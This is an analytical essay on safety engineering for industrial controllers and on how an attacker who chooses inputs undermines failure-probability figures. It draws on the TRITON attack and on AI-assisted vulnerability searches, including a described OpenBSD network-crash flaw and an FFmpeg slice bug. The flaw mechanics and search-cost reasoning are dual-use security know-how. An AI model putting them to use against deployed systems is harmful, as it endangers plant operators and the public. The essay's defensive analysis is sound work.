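# Fault Tolerance, Redundancy and Formal Verification Against Adversaries Who Search for Flaws

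## Accidents, attacks and the methods of safety engineering

Safety engineering keeps reactors, aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices from harming people when something goes wrong. Engineers design systems to tolerate faults, install more parts than the task needs, and sometimes prove mathematically that a design does what it should. They developed most of these methods for accidents, in which nobody chooses when or how a part fails. An attacker can choose both, and can search for the rare conditions under which a system fails, now often with the help of AI. Which of these methods still protect people against an attacker, and under what assumptions?

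A chemical plant with a pressure vessel might have two separate controllers. One runs the process, and the other, called a safety instrumented system, only shuts the plant down when it nears danger. In an introductory example from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which writes many of the standards in this field, the safety system has to open a relief valve within 2 seconds if the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Suppose this system has three parallel channels, each with its own pressure sensor and processor, and each able to do the job alone. The channels vote, and the valve opens when at least two of them signal for it. The Triconex Tricon, a commercial controller, combines three isolated control systems with two-out-of-three voting, according to Control Global's *Invensys' Triconex Controller Is Approved for Use in Nuclear Power Plants*.

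### Wear, mistakes and malice

A fault is a defect in a part or a design, and a failure occurs when the system stops doing what it must. A fault can remain in a controller for years before it causes a failure, and what will stop it depends heavily on how it got there.

Suppose the pressure sensor in channel A corrodes and sticks at 1.9 bar. This is a random hardware fault, caused by physical wear. When the vessel reaches 2.6 bar, channel A votes to keep the valve closed, but B and C vote to open it, and it opens. Voting also helps if the sensor sticks high, because channel A cannot shut the plant down by itself, so the operator does not lose a day's production to one faulty part.

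Now suppose that a programmer tried to filter out electrical noise by discarding any reading that climbs implausibly fast. In a runaway reaction the pressure really does climb that fast. All three channels run the same code, so they all discard the true reading and the vote is unanimous but wrong. This is a design fault, which is present in every copy and triggered by the same conditions every time. IEC classes the resulting failures as "systematic", along with those caused by wrong specifications, bad maintenance and careless modification. Designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and their attention shifted only as systems grew more complex. A study of 34 control-system incidents, which IEC cites from Britain's safety regulator, traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 20% to changes made in service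 and 15% to operation and maintenance. The sample is small, but extra channels would have done little about the largest group, because a wrong specification affects every channel.

A malicious act does not depend on wear or a programmer's mistake. An intruder who reaches the workstation from which staff program the controller could change the trip point in all three channels from 2.6 bar to 26 bar. The intruder could instead exploit the noise filter. In an accident, pressure would rise at just the wrong speed only by chance, but someone who has read the code and controls the feed pumps can produce that rise deliberately. This makes the filter a vulnerability, which is a fault that an attacker can use to do harm or remove a protection.

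### How engineers measure safety

Engineers measure the reliability of a shutdown controller by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. Failures per year of operation would be a poor measure because the controller is idle nearly all the time. For protections that have to act more than once a year, engineers use dangerous failures per hour instead.

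IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides the requirement into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below combine figures from IEC and the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, and apply to protections that are called on at most once a year.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
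| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The two columns are reciprocals. If a hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection, a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years. For the pressure vessel, the IEC asks for a factor of 150, or a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0067, which falls in SIL 2. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor through logic to valve, so a good controller is not enough if the valve tends to stick.

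Failure records for sensors and relays can support a number like this. Design faults are harder to quantify because a mistaken line of code has no wear-out rate. For these faults, safety standards require more rigorous development and testing at higher safety levels, which gives grounds for confidence but doesn't measure the probability of failure.

Civil aviation has the most famous target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, explains its origin. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a collective total was impractical, so they assumed at most 100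 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and it is based on rough estimates.

The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on the one-in-a-billion figure alone. Generally, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, and the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also applies numerical probabilities only to "statistically controllable" hazards, and its definition of an external event excludes sabotage. The one-in-a-billion figure was never meant to cover attackers, who change what such a probability means by choosing the conditions.

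### What each method was for

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working, or at least to fail harmlessly, when part of it is faulty. Designers assume that any single element will fail during a flight or a production run. To keep that failure from causing an accident, they isolate parts from one another, arrange for the crew to be warned, and give the system a path to a safe state, in which it can do no harm. The safe state for our plant is shutdown, so a sensible designer makes the relief valve spring open if the controller loses power.

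Redundancy, having more parts than the task needs, is the usual way to achieve fault tolerance, and engineers introduced it mainly against random hardware faults. Suppose three channels decide by majority vote, and each fails on demand with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if two or three channels fail together, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. If p is 1 in 100, the vote fails about 3 times in 10,000, roughly a thirtieth as often as a single channel. This improvement depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If a shared cause such as a flooded cabinet disables all three on 1 demand in 1,000, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the total rises to about 13 in 10,000, and more reliable sensors barely reduce it.

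Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a model of a system meets a stated specification. Computer scientists developed it to guard against design faults, because testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. *A High-Level View of Safety and Cybersecurity* repeats Edsger Dijkstra's point from 1972 that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible. A proof about our controller might show that, for every possible sequence of readings, the command to open the valve follows within 2 seconds whenever two sensors report 2.6 bar or more. It would have caught the problem with the noise filter. But the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 makes testing the main way to validate safety software and gives analysis a supplementary role.

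### The adversary

Calling a system "secure against attack" means little without saying which attack. Three things describe an adversary well enough for most purposes: their access, their knowledge and the number of trials they can run before money, time or secrecy runs out. Access is what they can reach and change, such as the office network, a sensor cable, the programming workstation or the controller's memory. Knowledge is what they know of the design, down to the device's model, its firmware version (firmware is the software built into the device) and the plant's own settings.

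All three mattered in the 2017 attack on a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant, which the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes to a Russian government research institute. The target was the plant's Triconex safety system, the same make as the voting controller above. The attackers got into the company's networks, worked their way across to the safety controllers and altered the firmware in their memory, which gave them complete remote control. They knew exactly which equipment they were targeting, since the malware fitted one controller model running a small range of firmware versions. The attack failed during a trial on the live system, when bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly. The plant shut itself down, and the investigation that followed exposed the intrusion. The fail-safe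 design deserves some credit, though the attackers' own faulty code triggered it. The attackers were also persistent, and later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

Attempts on a copy carry no such risk. Someone who buys the same controller, or runs its firmware on an ordinary computer, can feed it a million inputs and crash it repeatedly without setting off an alarm in any control room. These offline trials mostly take computing and skilled attention, and AI is making skilled attention much cheaper. A flaw in the firmware will carry over to the real plant, but the trip points, wiring and valve timings may differ, and an attacker who guesses them wrong will find out only on the live plant. The FBI's advice to operators includes isolating safety networks, locking cabinets, and having an alarm sound whenever a controller's key switch is in programming mode.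 These measures restrict access to the real system but don't reduce the number of trials an attacker can run on a copy elsewhere.

### Two disciplines and their standards

For a long time, safety engineers had a decent reason to leave attackers out of their analyses. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, trace the habit to the "air gap", the belief that control systems were cut off from outside networks, and to software so specific to one industry that outsiders would not know it. Security specialists meanwhile worked on information systems, under different laws and with different ideas of risk. Several languages, including Spanish and Russian, use the same word for safety and security. Clements and StJohn-Green, in *Safety Versus Security*, a 2023 conference paper on the nuclear industry, warn that a manager may refuse to fund security because "seguridad"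 already has a budget.

Safety and security analysts disagree more deeply about what they can take as given. Clements and StJohn-Green argue that safety analysts generally treat the system as fully defined by its design, whereas security analysts expect an adversary to change it. An adversary may deliberately cause an event that a safety analyst would call improbable, such as every redundant pump failing at once. Menon and Vidalis add that safety engineers calculate risk as likelihood times consequence and treat the two as independent. That works for a sensor, which corrodes at the same rate whether ten or ten thousand people live downwind, but an attacker may well prefer the plant with more people nearby.

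*A High-Level View of Safety and Cybersecurity* emphasizes the similarities instead. People in both fields look for weak points, strengthen them and monitor them, and an uneventful year doesn't show that the next one will be uneventful. That seems right as an account of the process, but it doesn't settle practical disagreements. For example, a security team wants to patch a known flaw at once, while a safety team has to revalidate the changed controller to the standard its role requires.

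The standards now require attention to both accidents and attacks, mostly through cross-references. IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027. According to IEC (2026), the new edition sets requirements on malicious action only within the hazard and risk analysis, and otherwise refers readers to IEC 62443, a separate series on industrial security. Process plants like ours also have a sector standard, IEC 61511, whose main part dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017.

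IEC 62443 is published in parts, each with its own editions. Under Part 3-2, which Singapore Standards has adopted as the national standard *SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026), designers divide a system into zones and the conduits that connect them, assess the risk to each, and set a target security level for each. Our shutdown controller would normally have its own zone. The security levels rise with the attacker's means, skill and motivation, and don't specify a probability of failure. The current edition of Part 4-1, which covers secure product development, dates from 2018, and IEC is preparing a second.

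In aviation, DO-326A is out of date. In October 2024, EUROCAE replaced the European equivalent, ED-202A, with ED-202B, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024). Aircraft programmes now use ED-202B and DO-326B, as Papageorgiou (2026) notes in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. These documents add the threat of "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", roughly hacking, to what certification covers. US law lags behind these standards. The FAA imposes security requirements through special conditions for particular aircraft designs, and the general rule it proposed in August 2024 was still not final in July 2026, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The GAO knows of no reported successful cyberattack on avionics.

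The first edition of the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), is still current. It requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risk throughout a vehicle's life but doesn't prescribe any particular technology. According to Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025), work on a second edition was due to begin in 2026 and take at least three years.

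An operator who follows all the rules for our chemical plant therefore has two ratings for the same controller. The first is a probability of failure on demand, 1 in 150, which doesn't account for anyone trying to cause the failure. The second is a security level, which specifies the kind of attacker the controller should withstand but not the probability that it will.

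## Failure probabilities when an opponent chooses the inputs

The shutdown controller's required failure probability, 1 in 150, is an average. Some dangerous rises in pressure are easy for the controller to handle and others are hard, so the average depends on how often each kind occurs. Write x for one possible input, P(x) for how often x occurs in normal use, and θ(x) for the chance that the system fails when it receives x. The probability of failure is then

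Q = Σ P(x) · θ(x)

where the sum covers every possible input. Engineers call P the operational profile. For a shutdown system, an input is a whole demand, including the speed of the pressure rise and anything else that affects the outcome. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the same weighted average for the chance that an intrusion detector misses an attack.

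The noise filter described earlier makes all three channels discard readings that climb too fast. Suppose 999 demands in 1,000 are slow enough to get past the filter, and the system fails on 2 in 1,000 of these because of worn parts and on every fast one. Then Q = 0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.003, which is better than the 0.0067 the plant needs. But an intruder who controls the feed pumps can make the next demand a fast one, and the system will certainly fail on it. The intruder leaves θ the same but replaces P with a distribution that puts all the weight on the worst input, so the probability of failure becomes the maximum of θ instead of its average.

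Most attackers have less control than that. If an attacker can make no input more than k times as common as it is in normal use, the failure probability cannot exceed kQ. Suppose our intruder can make fast rises at most 100 times as common, or 1 demand in 10. The failure probability then goes up from 0.003 to about 0.1, within the bound of 0.3. A low average therefore limits a weak attacker, but the bound stops being useful as k grows, and k is enormous for an attacker who can send any input at will.

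### Searching a copy

An attacker usually has to find the worst input first. Suppose one input in a billion triggers a fault. If the system receives one random input a second, the fault appears about once in 32 years, which may be longer than the plant operates. An attacker who runs the same software on an ordinary computer and tries 10,000 random inputs a second needs about 28 hours on average. The chance of success within 28 hours is about 63%, and it takes about 83 hours to reach 95%. Using a hundred computers would cut the average to about 17 minutes.

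This is a blind search, in which a failed trial gives no hint about what to try next. Suppose the trigger is one of the billion combinations of three settings, each with 1,000 possible values. If the program checks the settings one after another, and the attacker can watch which branch of the code runs, they can find the first value in at most 1,000 trials, then move on to the second. The whole search takes at most 3,000 trials, or 0.3 seconds. Someone who can read the three values in the code needs one trial. But if the program scrambles the settings together before testing them, as a cryptographic check does, the attacker cannot observe partial success and the search is blind again.

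An input can also be rare in normal use but not in a search. An operator's workstation may never send a message whose length field is zero, but a program that fills a one-byte length field at random will send one about every 256 messages. But a trigger that requires one exact 64-bit number would take about 58 million years to hit at 10,000 random guesses a second. The failure rate in service is therefore a poor guide to how long a search will take, which may be much shorter or much longer than the rate suggests.

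### Testing for very low failure rates

Even without an attacker, nobody can establish the lowest failure rates by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a required failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, or about one in 10 billion per hour. The mean time to failure must then be about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. The wait falls to about 114,000 years with 10 copies and 114 years with 10,000. Testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of a fault-tolerant system, and one failure would be weak evidence of the failure rate anyway.

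The same requirement looks even stricter when stated per input. A flight computer that reads its inputs 10 times a second can fail on only about 2.8 inputs in a million billion. If p is the probability of failure per input, the expected time until the first failure is the time per test divided by p. The same formula applies to an attacker's blind search. If the attacker draws inputs in the same proportions as normal use, finding a fault this rare at 10,000 trials a second would take about 1,140 years on average, or a little over a year on a thousand computers. A system that met the requirement would hold up fairly well against blind search, but nobody can run the test needed to show that a system meets it.

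Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what a tester should believe about a program that has run without failing. Suppose the tester began with no real opinion about the program, and it has run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours, so even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first. A tester can start with a favourable opinion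 instead, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on that opinion. In one of their examples, a tester who wants to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that the program has even odds of lasting a million must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

Testing is practical for more modest targets. About 450 simulated demands without a failure would give 95% confidence that our controller fails on no more than 1 demand in 150. Systems that receive few inputs are also easier to test, if the tester can supply inputs faster than they arrive in use. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million if each input took a tenth of a second to test.

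Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They now doubt other things, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the software that marks each answer is itself correct. The targets have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and a later reactor proposal asked for 10⁻⁹. IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level but states elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

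All of these tests draw their inputs from the operational profile. If fast pressure rises make up 1 demand in 1,000, a run of 450 demands has only about a 36% chance of including one. The controller could well pass its test with the noise filter's fault still in place, and the intruder at the feed pumps could then trigger it.

### From a safety figure to an attack

StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, argue that networked digital technology creates risks that existing safety analysis is inadequate to deal with. One could go further and hold that a safety figure is worthless as evidence about attacks. The argument for that has four premises:

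1. Engineers calculate the figure for an assumed profile of inputs.
2. An attacker chooses the inputs.
3. Some inputs trigger a dangerous failure.
4. An attacker who searches will find one.

That failures from design faults depend on the profile follows from the formula for Q. The profile matters less for worn parts, because a sensor corrodes at much the same rate whatever readings it produces. But an attacker may still be able to change how often the system has to act. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) pointed out that a safety argument is likely to be invalid if an intruder can invoke the safety function more often than its makers assumed. Suppose our controller fails on 1 demand in 150, purely from wear. With one demand every 10 years, it fails about once in 1,500 years. If an intruder forces a demand every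 day, we can expect a failure in about five months.

If θ(x) is zero for every input, Q is zero under any input profile, including one chosen by an attacker. Evidence that a program has no faults, which Littlewood and Strigini distinguish from evidence that its failure rate is low, therefore keeps its value against an attacker, at least for the inputs the evidence covers.

How freely an attacker can choose inputs depends on their access. An attacker who can reach only the office network may be unable to send the shutdown controller anything, and one who controls the feed pumps can raise the pressure only as fast as the pumps allow. The relevant quantity is the maximum of θ over the inputs the attacker can reach, which may be much lower than the overall maximum. But designers can underestimate what is reachable. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures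 of Computer Security*, define attacks broadly enough to include bribing staff and planting a trapdoor before the system goes into service. They add that an attacker's task is sometimes to invent an attack nobody has thought of, so a complete list of possible attacks may not exist even in principle.

Large programs almost certainly fail on some inputs. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A team that cares only about reliability can sensibly ignore such faults, but some may be useful to an attacker. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gives an example in which a defender finds 100,000 bugs in a year and an attacker finds one. The defender has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug, which implies about a million bugs in total. Anderson limits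 the argument to systems with enough different vulnerabilities "to do statistics", and a small shutdown program may not have that many. It may have no dangerous faults, and some of its faults may only open the relief valve unnecessarily.

Whether a search succeeds depends on how many trials the attacker can run and how much they learn from each one. The same fault took a billion trials on average, at most 3,000, or one, depending on what the attacker could see. AI mainly affects guided searches, by making it easier to read code and decide what to try next.

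The strong conclusion therefore goes too far for a small controller with few inputs that outsiders can reach. But when an attacker can copy a large program and run it on any input, I think its failure rate is little evidence of security.

### Whether chance applies to attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) answer the more basic objection that attacks have no probability because they are deliberate. Engineers once made a similar objection about systematic software failures. But "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, and nobody knows when the conditions that trigger it will next occur. Littlewood and Strigini argue that deliberate attacks are uncertain in the same way. Attackers know their own intentions but are unsure about the system, while its owner may understand the system but doesn't know what attackers will try or when. A probability expresses how strongly the owner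 believes an intrusion will occur.

They are right about this, and the formula for Q still holds, with P now standing for the owner's beliefs about what attackers will send. But a useful P is hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that once somebody discovers a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it, so the pattern of earlier intrusions no longer applies. They expect past data to help predict vandalism by large crowds, but consider statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. Attackers also control the mix of attacks, so an intrusion detector that caught nearly everything last year may do badly next year if they switch to attacks it tends to miss.

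Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues had earlier proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort instead of by time. Effort includes money, skill and hours spent studying a different copy of the system. This suits offline search, because the number of blind trials needed to find a fault doesn't depend on how long the plant has been running. But they could not tell how the chance of success changes as effort accumulates. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which should make later success less likely, but they also learn from their failures, which should make it more likely. If the two effects cancelled out, engineers could reuse a standard formula from reliability theory. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed up with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. Any such measure also needs regular revision,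 because a level of effort that deterred attackers ten years ago may not deter them now.

Some engineers reject probabilities even for accidental design faults, calling them a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two ways of certifying a system already involves judging which would lead to fewer accidents. Against an attacker, probability seems most useful for comparisons, such as whether one design resists a range of plausible attacks better than another. Putting a determined attacker's chance of success at 10⁻⁹ would require knowing far more about the attacker than any system owner does.

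### Murphy and Satan

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) compared designing cryptographic protocols to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors. Kevin Driscoll (2016), an engineer at Honeywell, argued in the same mailing-list discussion as Thomas that there is almost no difference between the two for the most critical systems. At required failure rates of 10⁻⁷ or lower, he wrote, nature can produce anything a human attacker can, except coordinated attacks on independent components. A system correctly designed for safety would then already withstand every other attack that matters to safety, and if such an attack could succeed, the safety claim was already false.

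Driscoll has good evidence that engineers underestimate nature. In *Murphy Was an Optimist* (2010), he estimates that a designer 20 years into a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. Those systems may fail only once in 10 million to a billion hours, so a designer's belief that something "can't happen" is very weak evidence. In May 2008, while a Space Shuttle was loading fuel, its four control computers came to disagree completely although none of them was faulty. Driscoll traces this to a cracked diode in a unit that sent them messages. The crack made the diode act as a capacitor, so the signal built up gradually, and some computers registered the first bits while others missed them. The unit repeated the bad messages 25 times a second. In another case, engineers had tested a routine on every possible combination of input and internal state. It still corrupted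 a second routine after a trivial change to a third, because the programmer numbered bits from 0 and the compiler numbered them from 1.

These cases show that strange failures happen, but Driscoll's conclusion also depends on how often they happen. A system can meet a requirement of one failure in a billion hours and still contain a fault whose trigger comes up once in a trillion hours. An attacker who finds that trigger can use it immediately. Driscoll's argument therefore works for faults that the design tolerates however rare they are, as under the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, but not for faults that are acceptable only because they are improbable.

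Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, objected that attackers plan strategically and probe repeatedly for weaknesses. Johnson (2016) thought nature would have to be "very persistent and energetic" to match them. Driscoll replied that he had seen failures in which a faulty part misled others in three different ways, several times a minute. Johnson answered by pointing to attacks on critical infrastructure that develop over months and draw on human and digital intelligence. The cracked diode was persistent, producing bad messages at a tremendous rate, but nothing the computers did affected the next message, whereas an attacker would have watched their responses and adjusted.

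Coq (2016), another participant, asked whether any system is demonstrably safe by Driscoll's standard, since nobody has rigorous evidence that any current system is impossible to compromise. Driscoll could consistently answer that none is, but that would give engineers no way to distinguish a controller that fails once in a century from one that fails every week.

Driscoll's exception for coordinated attacks is broad. If three channels fail independently, each on 1 demand in 1,000, all three fail together on one demand in a billion. But an intruder who changes the trip point from the programming workstation defeats all three at once.

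## Finding flaws and repairing certified systems

An intruder usually has to get through ordinary networking software to reach the workstation that programs the shutdown controller, and one flaw in that software may be enough. Many such flaws have survived for decades because few people could find them. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, credits the computer scientist Adam Chlipala with the clearest account of this, which is that most software was protected only by not being worth an expert's time. AI has greatly reduced the cost of that expert work.

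### What a search costs

In November 2026 the security company Forescout reported using generally available AI models, on a small budget, to search for flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes the method. Code scanners flagged suspicious patterns using 32 rules drawn from the team's earlier investigations. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, and finally the system ran the software and tried to trigger the flaw. It produced 312 distinct candidates, of which testing and review confirmed 99. Of these, 66 were new, and about half of the new ones were rated high or critical. Industrial equipment and medical devices contain these stacks, and Siemens has identified affected controllers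 in three of its building automation lines.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation another 80. The models cost $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. Forescout's earlier study, Project Memoria, found nearly 100 flaws in 18 months, according to SecurityWeek's *Nearly 100 TCP/IP Stack Vulnerabilities Found During 18-Month Research Project*. Manual code analysis took about nine of those months. Forescout's *Project Memoria* reports that some of the flaws were in a stack used in anaesthesia machines. The comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because the 90 hours exclude the work of building it and Project Memoria had already covered seven of the ten stacks. The system also missed 49 of the 82 known flaws the team used as a check.

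Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a larger search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They ran an Anthropic model on it about a thousand times. In each run, the model had an isolated copy of the program and its source code, a short request to find a vulnerability, and one file to focus on. The search cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

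Normal use reveals little about a flaw like this one, because genuine traffic never contains the values that trigger it. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data that it has sent and the other computer has not yet acknowledged. An incoming acknowledgement can close one gap and reveal another. If a single message closed the only gap on the list and also added a new one, the program would try to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted, and crash. To do this, the message would have to start both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far, which should be impossible. But OpenBSD never checked that the starting position was sensible, and it compared positions with 32-bit arithmetic, which wraps around. If an attacker puts the start about two billion bytes away, both comparisons come out true.

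Random testing can miss these conditions too. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had a 16-year-old flaw that appears only when a single frame has 65,536 slices, while real video uses a handful. The program stored slice numbers in a table where 65,535 also meant "no slice here", so a real slice with that number matched the empty entries. Testers had run FFmpeg on millions of randomly generated files without triggering the flaw, although a careful reader could see the mismatch in the code. Several hundred runs of the model, costing about $10,000, found this flaw and several others.

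The cost of finding bugs with AI is still falling. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) used AI to look for bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. The day after the article appeared, Anthropic released a new model and a new mode for its coding tool. Lebar's first experiments suggested that together they cut the cost of finding each serious bug to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, with very large error bars.

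### Flaws that don't crash anything

The faulty noise filter in our pressure controller is a logic bug, meaning the software runs without crashing but breaks a rule it should follow. Such a rule is called an invariant, and often nobody has written it down.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a test of four ways to find logic bugs with AI. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers took 21 known bugs from four libraries that handle databases, images and compression. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the unfixed code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. The model succeeded when one of its inputs made the unfixed and fixed versions behave differently. In the blind trials it had only the code, and in the informed trials the researchers also told it which rule the code should obey.

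| Method | Found blind, of 21 | Found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, in which the model works as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, which tries many generated inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out what inputs lead down each path | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model noticed while reading |

Methods based on reading and reasoning did far better than those based on running large numbers of inputs. Any testing tool can detect a crash, but it can detect a wrong answer only if it has the rule the code is supposed to follow. The gap between the two columns suggests that working out this rule is now harder for the model than finding where the code breaks it.

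Newer models are better at both. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, the most recent models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed up to 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the same three models found none, one and five. The improvement is still large, but Mythos 5.2's 56% success rate on those nine bugs is a better estimate for unfamiliar code than its 71% on all 21.

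The most important rule for a shutdown controller, that the valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, is well known. An attacker who has the code therefore starts with more information than the model had in the blind trials, but less than it had in the informed trials, where the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. The methods also worked on current software. Code review found a flaw that could have let unverified firmware through Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it.

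Attackers often have only the compiled program, such as firmware copied from a controller. In that case, Forescout's system first had to reconstruct readable code, which introduced errors and false alarms. Inspection cost about six times as much as with source code and took twice as long. That helps the vendor, who has the source, but finding a flaw without it is still very cheap, at about six times a few dollars.

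### False alarms and well-searched code

AI tools report many flaws that are not there. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested six fairly small models on a piece of FreeBSD code with a known flaw and on the repaired version, showing each model each version three times. All six found the flaw every time, but five also reported a flaw in the repaired code at least once, and three did so every time. Fort's company sells a system meant to catch such false reports, so it has an interest in the result, but other evidence supports it. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes a similar problem at the curl project, which maintains a tool for transferring data over networks. The project stopped paying outsiders for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after poor AI-written reports had helped push the share that proved genuine from above 15% to below 5%.

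The rate of false alarms depends a good deal on whether reported bugs can be checked automatically. For memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't, automatic tools can confirm that a bug is real. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports of such bugs that an earlier Anthropic model sent to the makers of Firefox were real. No such tool exists for most logic bugs, so somebody has to work out what the program should have done.

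Curl is also the best evidence that a program can become hard to break. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos scan that somebody else had run on 178,000 lines of its code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after some hours of review curl's security team judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty lesser bugs, nearly all of them genuine. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous 8 to 10 months, on top of years of fuzzing and paid audits. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, but the small yield reflects this earlier work at least as much as any weakness in the model. Very few industrial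 products have been tested and repaired so thoroughly.

### When both sides search faster

A defender can run the same search as an attacker and fix the flaws it finds. Ross Anderson set out the classic model of this contest in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), where he asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. His reasoning applies to anything that makes flaws easier to find.

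Suppose that a program contains many flaws, and that an hour of searching turns up a particular flaw with some small probability r, different for each flaw. Testers repair each flaw as soon as they find it. A flaw then survives t hours of searching with probability e^(−rt), and the rate at which further searching turns up flaws is

Σ r · e^(−rt) ≈ K / t

where the sum covers every flaw and K is a constant. The approximation comes from reliability-growth theory, which studies how systems improve as people find and fix their faults. It holds when flaws vary enormously in how hard they are to find. After a million hours, testers have removed almost every flaw that takes a thousand hours to find, and flaws that take a billion hours will hardly ever turn up. Most of the remaining risk comes from flaws that take somewhere around a million hours, and K measures how many flaws there are at each level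 of difficulty.

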